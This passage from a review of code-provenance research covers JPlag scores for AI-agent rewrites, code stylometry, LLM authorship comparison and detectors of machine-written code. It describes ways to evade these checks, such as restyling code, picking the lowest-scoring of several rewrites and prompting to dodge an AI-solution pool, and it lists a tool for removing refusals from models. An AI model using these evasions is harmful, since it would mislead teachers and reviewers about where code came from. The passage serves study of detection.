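| Deep-Live-Cam (face swapping) | 9.1% | 1.8% | 29.4% | 7 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
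| algo (private network set-up) | 6.8% | 2.2% | 48.2% | 7 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| agenticSeek (local AI agent) | 14.0% | 5.7% | 28.3% | 8 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| ChatTTS (speech generation) | 16.5% | 9.1% | 36.7% | 7 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| PDFMathTranslate (translation of papers) | 11.1% | 4.8% | 19.0% | 9 of 9 | 0 of 3 |
| heretic (removal of refusals from models) | 26.0% | 5.5% | 80.4% | 4 of 9 | 3 of 3 |

Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25%, and 34 of those also passed the tests. There is no agreed threshold for whole repositories, so Moumoula and colleagues chose 25% as a working figure and repeated the analysis at 15% and 30%. To see how JPlag scores unrelated code, they also compared rewrites of different projects with one another. Those scores had a median of 3.0% and a maximum of 10.5%. Twenty-two of the 54 rewrites scored 10.5% or lower against their own original, so JPlag could not distinguish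 them from unrelated code.

The scores also varied greatly between runs. Claude's three rewrites of algo, made with the same prompt, scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Differences between runs with the same project, agent and prompt accounted for 61% of the variance in the 54 scores. The project accounted for 14%, the choice of agent for 0.1%, and particular pairings of the two for the rest. In 7 of the 18 combinations of project and agent, the three scores fell on both sides of the 25% threshold.

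Part of the spread arose because some agents left original files in the finished repository, which probably explains the 80.4% for heretic, and some restructured the code again when they were supposed to be repairing it. But repetition still accounts for 52% of the variance without heretic, and for 54% on scores taken before the repairs.

### Comparing with programs for the same task

Since JPlag misses so many rewrites, Moumoula and colleagues looked for other traces of the original. They recorded which external libraries each rewrite imported. They also compiled a "fingerprint" of each original from details such as distinctive text strings, numbers and configuration values. (These fingerprints have nothing to do with the hashes that MOSS selects.)

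The rewrites kept 54% of the original's imports and 48% of its fingerprint, while unrelated projects contained only 10% and 13% of the same items. These differences made both signals look promising at first, but they were not enough to show that a detector would work.

However, any face-swapping program needs libraries for image processing and face recognition, so some of what a rewrite shares with the original comes from the task. Comparing the original with an unrelated program can't show how much. The right control is an independently written program that does the same job, because whatever the original shares with that program can't count as evidence of copying. The *Altai* test removes elements dictated by the task for much the same reason. Fedorov and colleagues' test of software birthmarks lacked this kind of control.

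One member of Moumoula's team therefore wrote a new program for each of the six tasks, using the test cases and a description of what the software had to do. These controls contained 54% of the original's imports, the same share as the rewrites. They also contained 50% of the details in a larger version of the original's fingerprint, compared with 44% for the rewrites. Both measures were slightly worse than guessing at separating rewrites from controls, with an AUC of 0.45 for imports and 0.40 for fingerprints.

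The two AUC values are very imprecise because there were only six controls. The 95% interval for fingerprints runs from 0.15 to 0.67, so a useful signal may still exist. On algo, the rewrites kept 49% of the fingerprint and the control kept 18%, and a gap remained when the researchers compared only the part of the program that both covered.

The controls were also less independent than their name suggests. The person who wrote them had read the originals, so the controls would not qualify as clean-room work, and some of the shared details may come from that knowledge. The same person also extended the controls after the team had seen its first results, and this extension reversed the direction of the difference for the face-swapping program. Moumoula and colleagues call the controls the weakest part of their design. The comparison supports the claim that detectors need same-task controls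 more strongly than the claim that imports and fingerprints are useless.

### How much a low score should count

A low similarity score is evidence of independent work only if independently written programs are more likely to score low than rewrites are. In the study, 78% of the ground-up rewrites made with the original at hand scored below 25% against it. Suppose that every independently written program also scores below 25%. If a reviewer initially thought independent work and such a rewrite equally likely, a score below 25% would raise the probability of independent work from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.78), or 56%.

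A high score is much more informative than a low one. Rewrites of different projects never scored above 10.5% against each other, so a score of 60% between two sizeable programs would be very hard to explain without a shared source.

Extremely low scores deserve somewhat more weight than the 25% threshold suggests. Only 6 of the 54 ground-up rewrites scored below 5%, and chardet's 1.3% is lower than any of the 69 scores. But nobody knows how often independent programs for the same task score that low. The six controls can't be used to estimate this, because the researchers accepted only those with 0% JPlag similarity to the original.

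A developer can also run an agent several times and publish the rewrite with the lowest score. In the study, three runs were enough to get a score below 25% for every combination of project and agent, and the lowest score was never above 17.2%. Moumoula and colleagues therefore advise anyone offered a low score as evidence to ask how many rewrites the developer made and how they chose the published one. Nothing in Blanchard's account suggests that he picked the lowest-scoring of several rewrites.

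These numbers may not apply to other software. All six projects are Python programs with fewer than 15,000 lines, and five are applications built on machine-learning libraries, whereas chardet's value lies in its own algorithms. The test cases ran only 20% to 58% of the original code, so a rewrite that passed may still behave differently in the code the tests didn't run. The study also includes no rewrites from a specification alone, which would be closer to what Blanchard set out to do.

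Moumoula and colleagues found that only the session record showed that an agent had access to the original code. They recommend keeping the original out of the agent's workspace and recording that separation, but acknowledge that nobody can enforce this separation for a model's training data.

Such records matter even more when the original code is secret. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, a set of free programs that a developer reportedly built with Claude's help to replace seven Adobe applications. The project calls them clean-room reimplementations, but it is unclear how much of the code Claude generated and how closely the developer directed its work. Adobe's code is proprietary, so outsiders cannot calculate a similarity score.

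## Checking code against an author's earlier work

A student who pays someone to write her homework may hand in a program that matches no known source. Her teacher can still compare it with her earlier programs. Code stylometry makes this comparison partly by using details that JPlag discards, such as names, comments and spacing, because programmers often choose them out of habit.

### Turning habits into numbers

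Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, developed the version of the method that later studies most often build on or try to defeat. They described each program with three kinds of features:

- Lexical features measure wording, such as how often each name and keyword occurs.
- Layout features record the use of tabs, spaces and blank lines, and whether an opening brace gets its own line.
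- Syntactic features describe the program's syntax tree, which shows how its statements and expressions nest. The most informative ones count pairs of directly connected elements, such as an `if` immediately inside a `for` loop.

For 250 programmers, this produced about 120,000 features, but only 928 of them helped to identify authors on their own. Of these, 1% were layout features, 44% were syntactic and the rest were lexical. In a test with 62 programmers, the syntactic features alone identified the author 96% of the time, compared with 89% for layout and lexical features together. This explains why the results hardly changed when a commercial tool replaced the names and removed comments and spacing.

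Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used a random forest of 300 decision trees to name a program's author. They trained each tree on a different random sample of the programs. A tree applies a series of tests to the features of a program, such as whether tabs make up more than a certain share of the file, and then votes for one programmer. The forest picks the programmer with the most votes.

The programs came from Google Code Jam, an international programming contest. Each programmer contributed nine short solutions, averaging about 70 lines. After training on eight of them, the random forest attributed the ninth correctly 95% of the time for 250 programmers who had all solved the same nine problems, and 93% of the time for 1,600 programmers from several years of the contest.

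### Why contest code is easy to attribute

A contest provides almost ideal conditions for attributing code, because one person normally writes each solution and every candidate author has written several. All the contestants solve the same problems, so differences between their programs mostly reflect style. In a shared repository, one developer may write the user interface and another the network code, so a classifier can learn to distinguish their tasks instead of their styles. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues note that their data cannot be used to test attribution when a project imposes a style guide or several people write one file.

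Many contestants also reuse a personal template of abbreviations and input routines, which makes their solutions easy to link. More skilled contestants were easier to identify. Contestants who solved only seven problems were identifiable 91% of the time, while those who went on to solve 14 were identifiable 96% of the time from their solutions to seven of the easier problems. Beginners in a programming course probably have less distinctive habits than either group.

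*Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (Horváth, 2026) compares contest code with coursework in C and Java. Horváth tested each classifier on assignments absent from its training data, so that it could not succeed just by recognising the assignment. A random forest ranked the right author first for 94% of programs from Kick Start, another Google contest. For coursework, with 100 or 200 candidate students, the average was 9%. This is well above the 1% at most expected from guessing, but too low for a teacher to base an accusation on.

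Students on the same course often start from the same skeleton and follow the same lecture examples, which limits how much personal style their code can show. The two collections also differ in other ways, such as program size, so shared assignments may not explain the whole gap. Horváth and colleagues found in their review that research in this field relies heavily on a few datasets. High accuracy on one of them is therefore a poor guide to how well the method will work in a classroom.

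### Testing a single claimed author

Researchers can allow for an author who isn't on the list by naming no one when the votes are too scattered. With 30 programmers, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues rejected any answer that had less than 15% of the votes. This excluded all 420 programs by outsiders and rejected only four correct answers for the 150 programs by people on the list. The margin was tiny, because one wrong answer for an outsider's program had 14.7% of the votes.

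Verification tests whether a claimed author wrote a program. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a random forest to separate one programmer's solutions from those of eight others, then tested it on new programs by that programmer and by an outsider absent from the training data. Over 80 trials, it accepted all of the claimed authors' programs but also about 18% of the outsiders'. Under contest conditions, a rejection was therefore strong evidence that someone else had written the program, but an acceptance was weaker evidence of authorship.

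A teacher with fewer resources could use a simpler procedure:

1. Collect programs that the student is known to have written, preferably recent ones in the same language.
2. Average their features into a profile.
3. Measure the distance between the profile and the disputed program.
4. Measure the distance between the same profile and other students' programs for the same task.
5. Choose a threshold with the help of programs whose authors are known.

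The following invented example uses three features. A real tool would use many more and put them on a common scale so that features with large values do not dominate.

| Feature | Four earlier programs | Profile (average) | Disputed program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 10 lines | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Average length of names, in letters | 6, 7, 8, 7 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Functions per 50 lines | 3, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

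Adding the differences gives a distance of 6.5. The teacher can interpret this number only by comparing it with others, because if the assignment called for many small functions, every solution would be far from the student's profile. Suppose five classmates' solutions to the same assignment are at distances of 4, 5.5, 6, 7.5 and 9 from the student's profile. Three of them are closer to her earlier work than her own submission is, which is a reason to look further.

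To choose a threshold, the teacher needs to know how far honest students stray from their own profiles. She could take an earlier supervised assignment by 20 students and compare each program with its author's profile, then with the other 19 profiles. This gives 20 distances for true authors and 380 for false ones. The results might look like this:

| Flag a program if its distance is above | True authors wrongly flagged | False authors correctly flagged |
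|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 228 of 380 (60%) |
| 8 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 114 of 380 (30%) |

The disputed program is suspicious under the first threshold but not under the second. The second threshold is higher, so it wrongly flags fewer honest students, but it misses 70% of the programs that someone else wrote.

Real coursework is at least as hard to separate by author as in this invented example. Horváth used a similar profile method with a different measure of distance, and its AUC was 0.70 on a set of coursework from 2022 and 0.63 on a set from 2024. A more elaborate method that learned how to weight each feature had an average AUC of only 0.56 on coursework, barely better than guessing, but scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on five sets of contest programs.

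### Asking a model to compare two programs

A reviewer can also show a general-purpose model two programs and ask whether the same person wrote them, without first building a profile of the author. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models this way on 200 pairs of C++ contest programs. Half the pairs had a single author, and the two programs in each pair always solved different tasks. The best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, were right about 89% of the time. Both are now old, so current models may do better.

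The wording of the prompt affected which mistakes the models made. When the prompt briefly mentioned layout, wording and syntax, GPT-4o failed to recognise 21 of the 100 same-author pairs and wrongly matched 2 pairs by different authors. When the prompt gave a long list of features to consider, the model missed 6 same-author pairs but wrongly matched 24 pairs by different authors. The longer prompt had a similar effect to loosening the threshold for a match. A teacher comparing students' submissions with their earlier work would therefore wrongly suspect more honest students with the short prompt.

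Choi and colleagues warn that the models may have been trained on the contest programs, so they also collected recent code from GitHub. They asked the models to choose among 500 C++ authors, given one sample of each author's code. The models compared up to 12 candidates at a time, and the best match from each group went on to the next round. They identified the right author about 65% of the time, at a cost of roughly $1.60 per program.

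Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACAA*, divide the comparison among several agents that run on the same model, Qwen3-80B-Instruct. Four of them examine layout, wording, syntax and broader programming patterns, such as how the author splits up a problem or handles unusual inputs. A coordinator combines their reports. When they conflict, it can order another check or a debate and give less weight to unreliable evidence. Ye and colleagues tested the system on 500 pairs from each of three collections:

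| Collection | F1 for "same author" | Different authors judged the same | Same author judged different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programs in C++ | 89.15% | 31 of 250 | 24 of 250 |
| GitHub code in Java | 85.37% | 0 of 265 | 60 of 235 |
| GitHub code in C | 74.84% | 46 of 250 | 73 of 250 |

The last column matters most to someone accused of submitting another person's work. On the C code from GitHub, MACAA would cast doubt on a true author in 29% of cases. The F1 scores are also less impressive than they look, because always answering "same author" would score about 67% when half the pairs share an author. Three trained classifiers in the comparison, including one based on the 2015 method, scored 63% to 70%, about the same as that constant answer. In a separate experiment on C++ contest pairs, the complete MACAA system scored 83.08%, compared with the headline figure of 89.15%, which suggests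 that the headline figure is not very stable.

Comparing programs in different languages is harder because each language has its own syntax and conventions. MACAA gave most weight to programming patterns in these comparisons. Its F1 score was 80.00% on a mixed set of Python, Java, Go and C++, and 69% to 76% on six fixed combinations of languages. For Java paired with Haskell, all three trained classifiers did better than MACAA.

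### When someone changes the style on purpose

All these results come from tests in which nobody tried to mislead the tool. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) tested two leading attribution methods, one of them from the 2015 study, on contest code by 204 programmers. The researchers used software to change the style of each program without changing its output. Accuracy fell from over 88% to 1%, and most of the programs needed changes to fewer than five lines.

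The software could also imitate a chosen programmer. In tests with 20 programmers, 77% of the attempts succeeded against one method and 81% against the other. When the software had no access to the attribution method while making its changes, it still succeeded about half the time against the 2015 method. Fifteen people who tried to tell altered programs from originals were right 60% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. Quiring and colleagues warn that someone could use such imitation to provoke false allegations. A close match with a programmer's style is therefore weak evidence against her if somebody has a motive to frame her.

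Training can make attribution more robust. *RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) added altered programs to the training data and made other changes to the training process. Across four collections of C, C++ and Java code, the average success rate fell by 22.8 percentage points, to about 6%, for attempts to imitate another author's style, and by 41.0 points, to about 24%, for attempts to hide an author's style. In the worst case, hiding still worked for 60% of the programs. On unaltered code, the new training raised the average accuracy of one attribution method by 2.6 points and lowered that of the other by 6.5.

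The models that Choi and colleagues tested had no such training. On pairs that included a restyled program, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o were right only 54% to 66% of the time, or up to 70% when the prompt included a warning about possible changes. They rarely mistook an imitation of an author's style for that author's work. Most of their mistakes came from failing to match an author's ordinary program with a restyled one by the same person. A student who uses a tool to tidy up her own program could therefore look like a different author.

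No anonymising tool can guarantee anonymity against every possible attribution method, although a particular method is easy to fool. Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *I still know it's you!*, prove this by considering two authors whose programs behave identically. If an anonymising tool left any difference between the programs, an attribution method could use it to tell the authors apart, so the tool would have to turn both programs into exactly the same code. But a tool that always did this could also determine whether any two programs behave identically, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do that in general.

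Horlboge and colleagues also tested four ways of disguising code written by 30 programmers. The disguises reduced attribution accuracy from roughly 70% to between 3% and 39%. After the attribution methods had trained on code disguised in the same way, accuracy recovered to more than 50% for three of the disguises. For the strongest disguise, accuracy was 12% with one method and about 25% with the other, well above the 3% expected from guessing. But to train a method this way, an investigator has to suspect a particular kind of disguise and be able to produce examples of it.

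### Students change, and agents adapt

Students' programs can depart from their earlier style for innocent reasons. Horváth mentions learning a better approach, following an example more closely, receiving permitted help, changing editor or solving a task that needs a different structure. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues identified 24 of 25 programming contestants from code the contestants had written two years earlier, but the style of people who keep entering contests probably changes less than that of beginners.

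The earlier work may also be a poor reference. Horváth's course records show who submitted each program but not who wrote it. If someone else has been writing a student's homework since the first week, the profile will reflect that person's habits, and the student's own work will look suspicious. Programs written in a supervised session are safer, although students may write differently under time pressure. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suggest "gentle questioning" when one student's work resembles another's, and a mismatch with a student's own profile should be handled just as cautiously.

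A coding agent's earlier work is a much less reliable reference than a student's. A student takes her habits from one assignment to the next, but an agent's choices also depend on the prompt, any standing instructions and the conventions of the repository it is editing. Its pull requests in two different repositories may therefore look like the work of two programmers. In Moumoula and colleagues' experiment, rewrites resembled the original less when the prompt also asked for a different programming style. An agent's provider may also replace the underlying model without changing the agent's name.

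Many projects run an automatic formatter on all contributions, which can also make different authors' code look alike. In Quiring and colleagues' test, a formatter cut a layout-only classifier's accuracy from 27.5% to 4.5%. With comments removed and layout standardised in Horlboge and colleagues' C programs, the 2015 method picked the right author from a list of just 30 only 69% of the time.

The best code to compare with an agent's pull request is recent work by the same agent in the same repository, with the same model and instructions. Even then, a mismatch may only mean that the developer wrote a different kind of prompt. A match wouldn't be enough to identify the agent either, since others may run on the same model, though classifiers can use style to distinguish some models and agents. If the pull request comes from a developer's personal account and the reviewer suspects that an agent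 wrote it, the reviewer should compare it with code the developer wrote before using agents, because later code may already show an agent's habits.

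## Telling machine-written code from human-written code

A new student or a first-time contributor has no earlier code for comparison. An AI-code detector doesn't need any, because it compares the program with what people and models usually write. Some detectors measure how predictable the code is, and others learn from labelled examples. A teacher can also ask a general-purpose model whether the code is machine-written, or compare a submission with AI solutions to the same assignment.

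### The habits that detectors use

*Whodunit* (Idialu, Mathews and colleagues, 2024) compares two Python programs that add up the palindromes in a range of numbers. ChatGPT put the palindrome test in its own function and separated the parts of the program with blank lines. The human programmer wrote seven lines without a separate function or any blank lines.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Between Lines of Code*, measured such differences on 10,000 Python functions from GitHub projects. They had the model CodeLlama write the same functions from their opening lines and comments, then calculated how predictable each token was. Tokens here are the units in which a language model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word or a line break, rather than JPlag's structural elements. The machine's tokens were more predictable in every category, but the gap was nearly four times as wide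 for spaces and line breaks as for names. The gap for comments was almost as wide as the gap for spaces and line breaks. CodeLlama spaced its code more regularly than people did, whose spacing varied from one person to the next.

These are patterns in the output of one model with particular settings. When Shi and colleagues raised CodeLlama's temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, it wrote longer functions and many more comments. Commenting also depends on the prompt. Idialu and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote no comments when they asked only for a program, but commented on almost every line when they asked it to explain the code. They therefore deleted all comments before training their detector.

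The human-written code used for comparison also varies. Bashir (2025) found in *Using pseudo-AI submissions for detecting AI-generated code* that ChatGPT gave variables meaningful names where beginners used abbreviations or single letters. Yu's bachelor's thesis, *Detecting AI-Generated Code in Student Programming Learning Using Pre-trained Language Models* (2026), cites earlier research that found nearly the opposite, with models choosing generic names and developers choosing specific ones. A descriptive name may therefore suggest AI-generated code in a first-year course but human-written code in a professional project.

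Teachers use some of the same cues. One instructor quoted in *Editrail* (2026) thought AI code "too beautiful and concise" for a student. In interviews for *To Police or to Guide* (2026), instructors said they could still look for language features that the course had not yet covered. However, students who programmed before the course or read ahead may also use those features in their own code.

### Measuring how predictable the code is

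A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token. A detector can run the same calculation on finished code to see whether the writer consistently chose tokens with a high probability. Providers of commercial models rarely disclose all these probabilities, so detectors often use a smaller open model as a substitute.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, developed a well-known test of this kind:

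1. Run the text through a language model and record the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position.
2. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens that the writer actually used. The sum is the text's log-probability.
3. At each position, draw a replacement token at random according to the model's probabilities, leaving the original text before it unchanged. Do this many times (10,000 by default) and calculate the log-probability of each set of replacements.
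4. Subtract the mean of these values from the text's own log-probability, and divide by their standard deviation.

In symbols:

score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the log-probability of the text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the replacements. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the test labels the text as machine-written.

Suppose, for example, that a text has 20 tokens and that the model gives three options for each one, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. The total log-probability of the replacements then has a mean of −16.0 and a standard deviation of 3.1.

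| What the writer chose | Log-probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest option all 20 times | −7.1 | 2.8 |
| The three options 14, 4 and 2 times | −16.0 | 0 |

The second writer chose each option exactly as often as the model's probabilities predict, so the score is zero. A model set to a low temperature behaves more like the first writer. On ordinary prose, Bao and colleagues found scores around 3 for machine-written text and close to 0 for human text. Their test caught 80% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones.

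This signal is weaker in code because syntax leaves the writer few choices. In Python, for example, a colon must follow the condition of an `if` statement. Suppose syntax dictates 16 of the 20 tokens in the toy text. Those tokens have a probability of almost 1, so they add almost nothing to the log-probability or its spread. A writer who takes the likeliest option at the other four positions scores only 1.3. A person whose choices follow the probabilities would also take the likeliest option every time in 24% of such texts, compared with less than 0.1% of texts with 20 free choices, so no threshold can reliably separate the two writers.

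Short programs cause the same difficulty. DetectGPT, the slower predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, failed on two sets of AI solutions that averaged 59 and 49 tokens, and *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) attributes this partly to their short length. Detection also depends on the programming language. In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024), a test based on predictability scored 91% on C and C++ but only 64% on Python, possibly because C leaves more room for personal style.

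Researchers have found two ways to recover some of the signal that distinguishes machine-written code. Shi and colleagues' detector, DetectCodeGPT, inserts random spaces and line breaks into a program and measures how much less predictable the program becomes. The change is usually larger for machine-written code because its spacing is more regular. Over 24 combinations of model, temperature and source of code, DetectCodeGPT had an average AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.64 for DetectGPT. But for CodeLlama's versions of GitHub functions, its AUC fell from 0.91 at a low temperature to 0.72 at a higher one. It also misclassified a neatly spaced human program as machine-written.

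In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning*, Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues (2025) supply the missing task description. Without one, a model's uncertainty about a program reflects both what the program will do and how its author will write it, and only the second helps much in identifying the author. Their method uses CodeLlama to infer a task description from the code, places it before the program, and measures the average entropy of the code tokens, which is the model's uncertainty about what comes next. Low entropy suggests that a machine wrote the code.

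They tested this on short Python exercises with solutions from seven models. Without a task description, entropy had an average AUC of 0.56, hardly better than guessing. Adding one guessed description raised the AUC to 0.92, and averaging over four raised it to 0.94. The commercial models in the test, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old.

### Training a classifier on labelled examples

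A classifier learns the differences between human-written and machine-written code from programs whose origin is known. The researcher collects programs of both kinds, turns each one into numbers and trains the classifier on most of them. The researcher then uses the rest to choose a threshold and measure the accuracy.

A classifier can use style features like those used to identify individual programmers. Idialu and colleagues calculated 140 such features for solutions to 399 problems from the competition site CodeChef. People wrote half of the solutions, all in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and GPT-4 wrote the other half. The classifier had an F1 of 0.91, or 0.89 without the features that a cheat could easily change, such as empty lines.

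A detector can also use an embedding, a list of numbers with which a pretrained model represents a whole program. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) compared embeddings with style features on a benchmark of 600,000 programs, mostly in Python. A random forest using style features had an F1 of 97.1%, compared with 96.5% for a simpler classifier using embeddings from CodeBERT, a model trained on code. Indentation and the share of blank lines were among the most useful style features.

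The test favoured the classifiers because Nirob and colleagues split one collection at random into training and validation sets, so the classifiers had already seen code from the same sources. Some of the cues may reflect where the code was collected rather than whether a person or a machine wrote it. For example, if many of the human programs came from a website whose users indent with tabs, a classifier could learn to label code with tabs as human-written.

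Researchers can also fine-tune a code model, which means training it further on labelled programs, so that it classifies code as human-written or machine-written itself. *LLM-Based Explainable Detection of LLM-Generated Code in Python Programming Courses*, presented at the education conference SIGCSE in 2026, reports over 99% accuracy for models fine-tuned on student and AI programs. These models also explain each classification, which they learned to do from explanations that GPT-4o wrote. Instructors checked both the classifications and the explanations. An explanation that convinces an instructor may still not be the reason for the classification, because the model learned to produce it as separate text.

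These results support using trained detectors where the models and tasks are familiar. A large course can come close to these conditions because it often sets similar assignments every year and may have kept submissions from before ChatGPT. *Detecting AI Generated Code in Introductory Programming Courses*, also from SIGCSE 2026, describes a detector for a C++ course of about 350 students. Its developers trained it on thousands of student programs and an equal number of AI solutions. They built it after the course had cited 10% to 15% of its students for copying directly from models.

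Machine-written code is harder to detect in collections that mix models, programming languages and sources. *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2024) used code from four models in Python, Java and C++, including functions from real projects. Its best classifier, based on embeddings of the programs' syntax trees, had an F1 score of 82.55%.

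### Asking a general-purpose model

Pasting a submission into a chatbot and asking who wrote it takes much less preparation, but the high false positive rates that Burger and colleagues found are a strong reason not to rely on the answer. They also asked each model how certain it was. GPT-4 Turbo's average stated confidence was 89.9% when it was right and 89.1% when it was wrong, so a teacher could not use the stated confidence to tell which answers were reliable. The reasons the models gave also did not appear to explain their choices.

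Suh and colleagues tried the approach on code with GPT-3.5. They first asked the model a plain question, then added two human and two AI programs as examples, and finally fine-tuned it on labelled code. Only fine-tuning worked well, with an average F1 of about 82% on code from ChatGPT. The fine-tuned model is in effect another trained classifier, and it lost most of its advantage on collections it had not been trained on. Current models may judge code better than GPT-3.5 did, but a teacher should test them on human programs before trusting them.

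### Comparing a submission with a pool of AI solutions

Bashir's method checks whether a program resembles what a model writes for the same assignment, a narrower question than whether code looks machine-made in general.

1. The teacher asks a model to solve the assignment several times, with different prompts. Bashir used 14, including requests to write like a beginner, avoid `if` statements or produce a solution unlike the previous one.
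2. A comparison tool (Dolos, in this case) measures the similarity between each submission and each solution in the pool.
3. The teacher takes a closer look at submissions that closely match any of the solutions.

Bashir also gives the pool to the students along with the assignment, as a warning that similar work will attract attention.

In a trial, 43 students on an introductory C course each submitted two programs for each of two assignments, one they wrote themselves and one they had an AI tool generate. They could earn bonus marks if the generated program was unlike the pool, which gave them a reason to evade the method.

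| Submissions | Lowest similarity to the pool | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment 1, students' own work | 3% | 14% | 25% |
| Assignment 1, AI-generated | 21% | 59% | 87% |
| Assignment 2, students' own work | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Assignment 2, AI-generated | 20% | 60% | 88% |

Every generated program had a match of at least 82% with a solution in the pool. Bashir reports an accuracy of over 96%, but not the threshold used or the number of errors. The students' labels were also unusually clean. A student who wants to cheat may edit the generated program or combine it with her own code, and the trial included no such mixtures.

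The method depends on a model producing similar solutions each time. The 14 prompts produced only five distinct groups of ChatGPT solutions, so Bashir suggests that five examples are enough. But in Sağlam and Schmid's tests, GPT-4's solutions to a single assignment were much less alike. Those tests used JPlag and different tasks, so the results are not directly comparable, but five examples may be too few for some assignments.

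Bashir found one prompt that reduced the match considerably. It asked ChatGPT to add features that the assignment did not require, and the average highest similarity fell to 42%. When he had a model remove those features, it rose to 90%. Very short tasks are a more basic limitation, as they are for JPlag. For tasks of up to 15 lines, the similarity between old student programs and the pool reached 48%, compared with 18% for longer tasks.

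An earlier experiment also suggests that the teacher should generate the examples rather than wait for them to turn up in the class. In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?*, Wang, Akins and colleagues (2023) ran MOSS and JPlag on sets of 100 programs. They flagged a program if its closest match was a known AI solution and the similarity was above a fixed threshold. The tools performed poorly when 5 of the programs came from ChatGPT, and much better when 50 did. A reviewer could have several agents fix the same bug and compare their fixes with a pull request, unless the fix is only a few lines long.

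### How detectors and teachers did on student work

The first classroom studies tested detectors built for essays and are now mainly of historical interest. Pan, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code*, collected human solutions to 5,069 Python problems and had ChatGPT solve the same problems. They varied the prompts or altered the results to produce 13 versions of the AI code. Most of the accuracy figures for the five detectors they tested were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

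The detectors made opposite errors. With ordinary prompts, GPTZero correctly labelled 99% of the human programs but only 0.2% of ChatGPT's. DetectGPT labelled 72% of the human programs as AI-generated. Sapling, the best of the five overall, was right about 60% of the time. These tools were trained on prose, so the results are weak evidence about detectors trained on code.

Teachers did better than these tools, but not well enough to act on their judgement alone. In Wang and colleagues' 2023 survey, ten instructors and teaching assistants read 14 ChatGPT solutions and 18 student solutions to four assignments from two introductory courses. On average, they recognised 69% of the AI solutions and wrongly suspected 22% of the student ones. Individual F1 scores ranged from 40% to 100%, and more experienced participants did better. Seven of the ten found the task very time-consuming. The survey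 was small and used ChatGPT 3.5, so it can't show how well teachers would recognise code from current models.

More recent work applies detectors to whole courses, where nobody knows the true author of each program. *The Clash of Codes* (Zuzarte-Reis, Tajdini and Verano Merino, 2026) compared two cohorts of beginners and found a shift from copying classmates to solutions that resemble AI output. The SIGCSE study of Python courses applied its detector to past years and also found a sharp rise in AI-generated submissions.

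The size of such a trend is harder to establish than its direction. Yu trained a classifier on C coursework from a University of Göttingen course that allowed AI tools, and it recognised 75% of the AI programs in a labelled test. When Yu applied it to 44,258 submissions, it classified 20% of the code since ChatGPT's release as AI-generated. At 75% recall, the true share would be 27% if the classifier never flagged a human program, but almost zero if it wrongly flagged 20% of them, a slightly lower error rate than that of the teachers in Wang and colleagues' survey.

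## How detection weakens with new models, new kinds of code and rewriting

If a teacher trains a detector on last year's homework, the training data matches this year's homework in programming language, kind of exercise and perhaps the AI model students use. An agent's pull request may differ in all three. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of these differences by changing one at a time and measuring how far a detector's score falls.

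### New languages and new kinds of code

AICD Bench is among the largest of these tests, with two million samples in nine programming languages. Orel and colleagues trained 15 detectors on 500,000 of its solutions to algorithm puzzles, then tested them on a million programs that included unfamiliar languages and kinds of code.

| Test programs | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar language, algorithm puzzles | 0.63 |
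| New language, algorithm puzzles | 0.42 |
| Familiar language, new kind of code | 0.20 |
| New language, new kind of code | 0.21 |

A new kind of code weakened detection more than a new language did, and changing both was no worse than changing the kind of code alone. Puzzle solutions are short and have few comments, whereas research code often includes long explanations. Orel and colleagues found that the detectors relied heavily on standard features of contest code, such as `#include` lines and `class Solution`. Explanatory words often led the detectors to label human code as AI. A detector trained only on puzzle solutions may therefore mistake a person's carefully documented function for AI code.

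*Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025), an earlier collection by some of the same researchers, shows that the problem isn't limited to puzzles. They trained copies of one detector on different kinds of code. The table gives each copy's weighted F1 scores, in which each class counts in proportion to its size.

| Training code | General software | Algorithm puzzles | Research and data science |
|---|---|---|---|
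| General software | 99.3% | 53.7% | 76.5% |
| Algorithm puzzles | 49.6% | 98.3% | 60.8% |
| Research and data science | 47.0% | 48.0% | 72.6% |
| All three | 99.2% | 98.2% | 87.6% |

A detector that scored 99% on general software was barely usable on puzzles, and the reverse was also true. Training on all three kinds of code removed most of this drop in performance. Switching programming languages hurt performance less, especially between related languages. A version trained only on C and C++ scored 97% on Java and C#, but 74% on Python and 67% on Go.

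### How a trained detector can do worse than guessing

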